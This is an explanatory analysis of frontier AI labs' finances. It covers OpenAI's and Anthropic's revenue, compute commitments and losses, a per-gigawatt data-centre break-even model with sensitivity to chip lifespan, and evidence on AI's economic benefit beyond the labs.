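OpenAI's plans depend on revenue growing almost tenfold, from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. Over those five years, it expects to earn $840 billion and spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. If revenue were 20% lower and costs did not change, the shortfall would be $446 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would run out by 2028 under its own forecast.

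Anthropic's obligations are on a similar scale. It expects to spend about $448 billion of its total commitments before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages about $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute even if its customers, who mostly pay for what they use, cut back or leave.

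Anthropic's recent results show that the amount of compute a company has is a poor guide to its profit. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss in the third, when it had more compute and more revenue. Its third-quarter costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the much larger net loss of $23.3 billion mainly to computing costs, but Nolan reports that most of it came from an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's convertible notes had become more valuable, which counts as a cost even though the company paid no cash.

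### A break-even example for one gigawatt

Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200s. It costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To cover these costs and give investors the return they expect, it must earn $8.5 billion a year over the life of the equipment.

The rest of the calculation uses some assumptions about the lab that rents the site:

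1. At 2,090 watts per GB200, 1 gigawatt runs about 478,000 of them, or 1.21 million H100e.
2. If a customer rents them for every hour of the year, the owner breaks even at $8.5 billion ÷ (1.21 million × 8,760) ≈ $0.80 per H100e-hour.
3. Suppose the owner adds 40% to its costs and charges the lab $11.9 billion a year.
4. Suppose the lab spends another 31 cents on staff and other things for each dollar of compute, as OpenAI's plan implies. Its total cost is about $15.6 billion.
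5. The lab breaks even if it earns $15.6 billion a year per gigawatt, or $1.31 for each dollar of compute.

If only a third of a lab's chips serve paying customers, the lab has to earn about $4.40 per H100e-hour from those chips to cover its research as well, nearly four times what it pays to rent them.

The useful life of the chips makes a large difference, because servers account for about 60% of the total cost:

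| Life of the IT equipment | Owner's cost per year | Owner's break-even rent per H100e-hour | Revenue the lab needs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | $7 billion | $0.66 | $12.8 billion |
| Epoch AI's main assumption | $8.5 billion | $0.80 | $15.6 billion |
| 3 years | $13 billion | $1.23 | $23.8 billion |

The building cost is uncertain too. The investment firm Bernstein put it at $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia at $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives an estimate of $44 billion. At $55 billion, the owner's yearly cost would be about $12 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure is based on future chips, which would also do more computation per gigawatt.

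Anthropic should have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, according to The Indian Express. Dividing its revenue at the third-quarter rate by 3.5 gives about $19 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI projected revenue of $70 billion for the end of the year, and outside analysts expected it to have 5–6 gigawatts, which works out to $12–14 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic would be above the main break-even figure and OpenAI below it, but both would lose money if their chips lasted only three years. These figures are rough because nobody has said whether the gigawatts include cooling, and because Anthropic's short-term chips cost far more than the example assumes.

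The owner's position is safer than the lab's. Even with a three-year life, the break-even rent of $1.23 is below the $1.30 to $1.60 that customers were paying on long contracts in August 2025. But the owner still needs a tenant who can pay for the whole term, and at many new sites the tenant is a lab that has not yet made a steady profit.

### Benefit outside the labs

Business spending on AI is some evidence that AI helps businesses. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. But businesses can also spend more than the benefits justify. Hindustan Times describes a short-lived craze earlier in the year for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, after which companies began to watch their bills. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers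 who were breaking its rules, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These customers probably include rival labs training models on Claude's answers.

Revenue can also understate the benefit. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips may pay the developer nothing either.

More AI work does not necessarily produce proportionally more finished work. Anthropic's engineers are an extreme example. In the third quarter of 2026 the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote about 90% of the company's new code in September. Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold in a year, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. The two figures cover different periods, and revenue grew for many reasons besides faster programming, but revenue per employee clearly did not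 rise 45-fold with the amount of code. Code has to be reviewed, tested and wanted by somebody before it is worth anything, and AI can produce a lot of code that adds little.

National statistics mostly show the cost of AI so far. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That figure counts spending on data centres and equipment, so it would have been the same if the chips had then sat idle. The research firm IDC forecasts a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion worldwide through 2031, which Anthropic told investors was probably too low. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, so the forecast amounts to a few percent of output a year. Counting chips can't test the forecast, because the economic impact depends on how much useful work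 people get from them.
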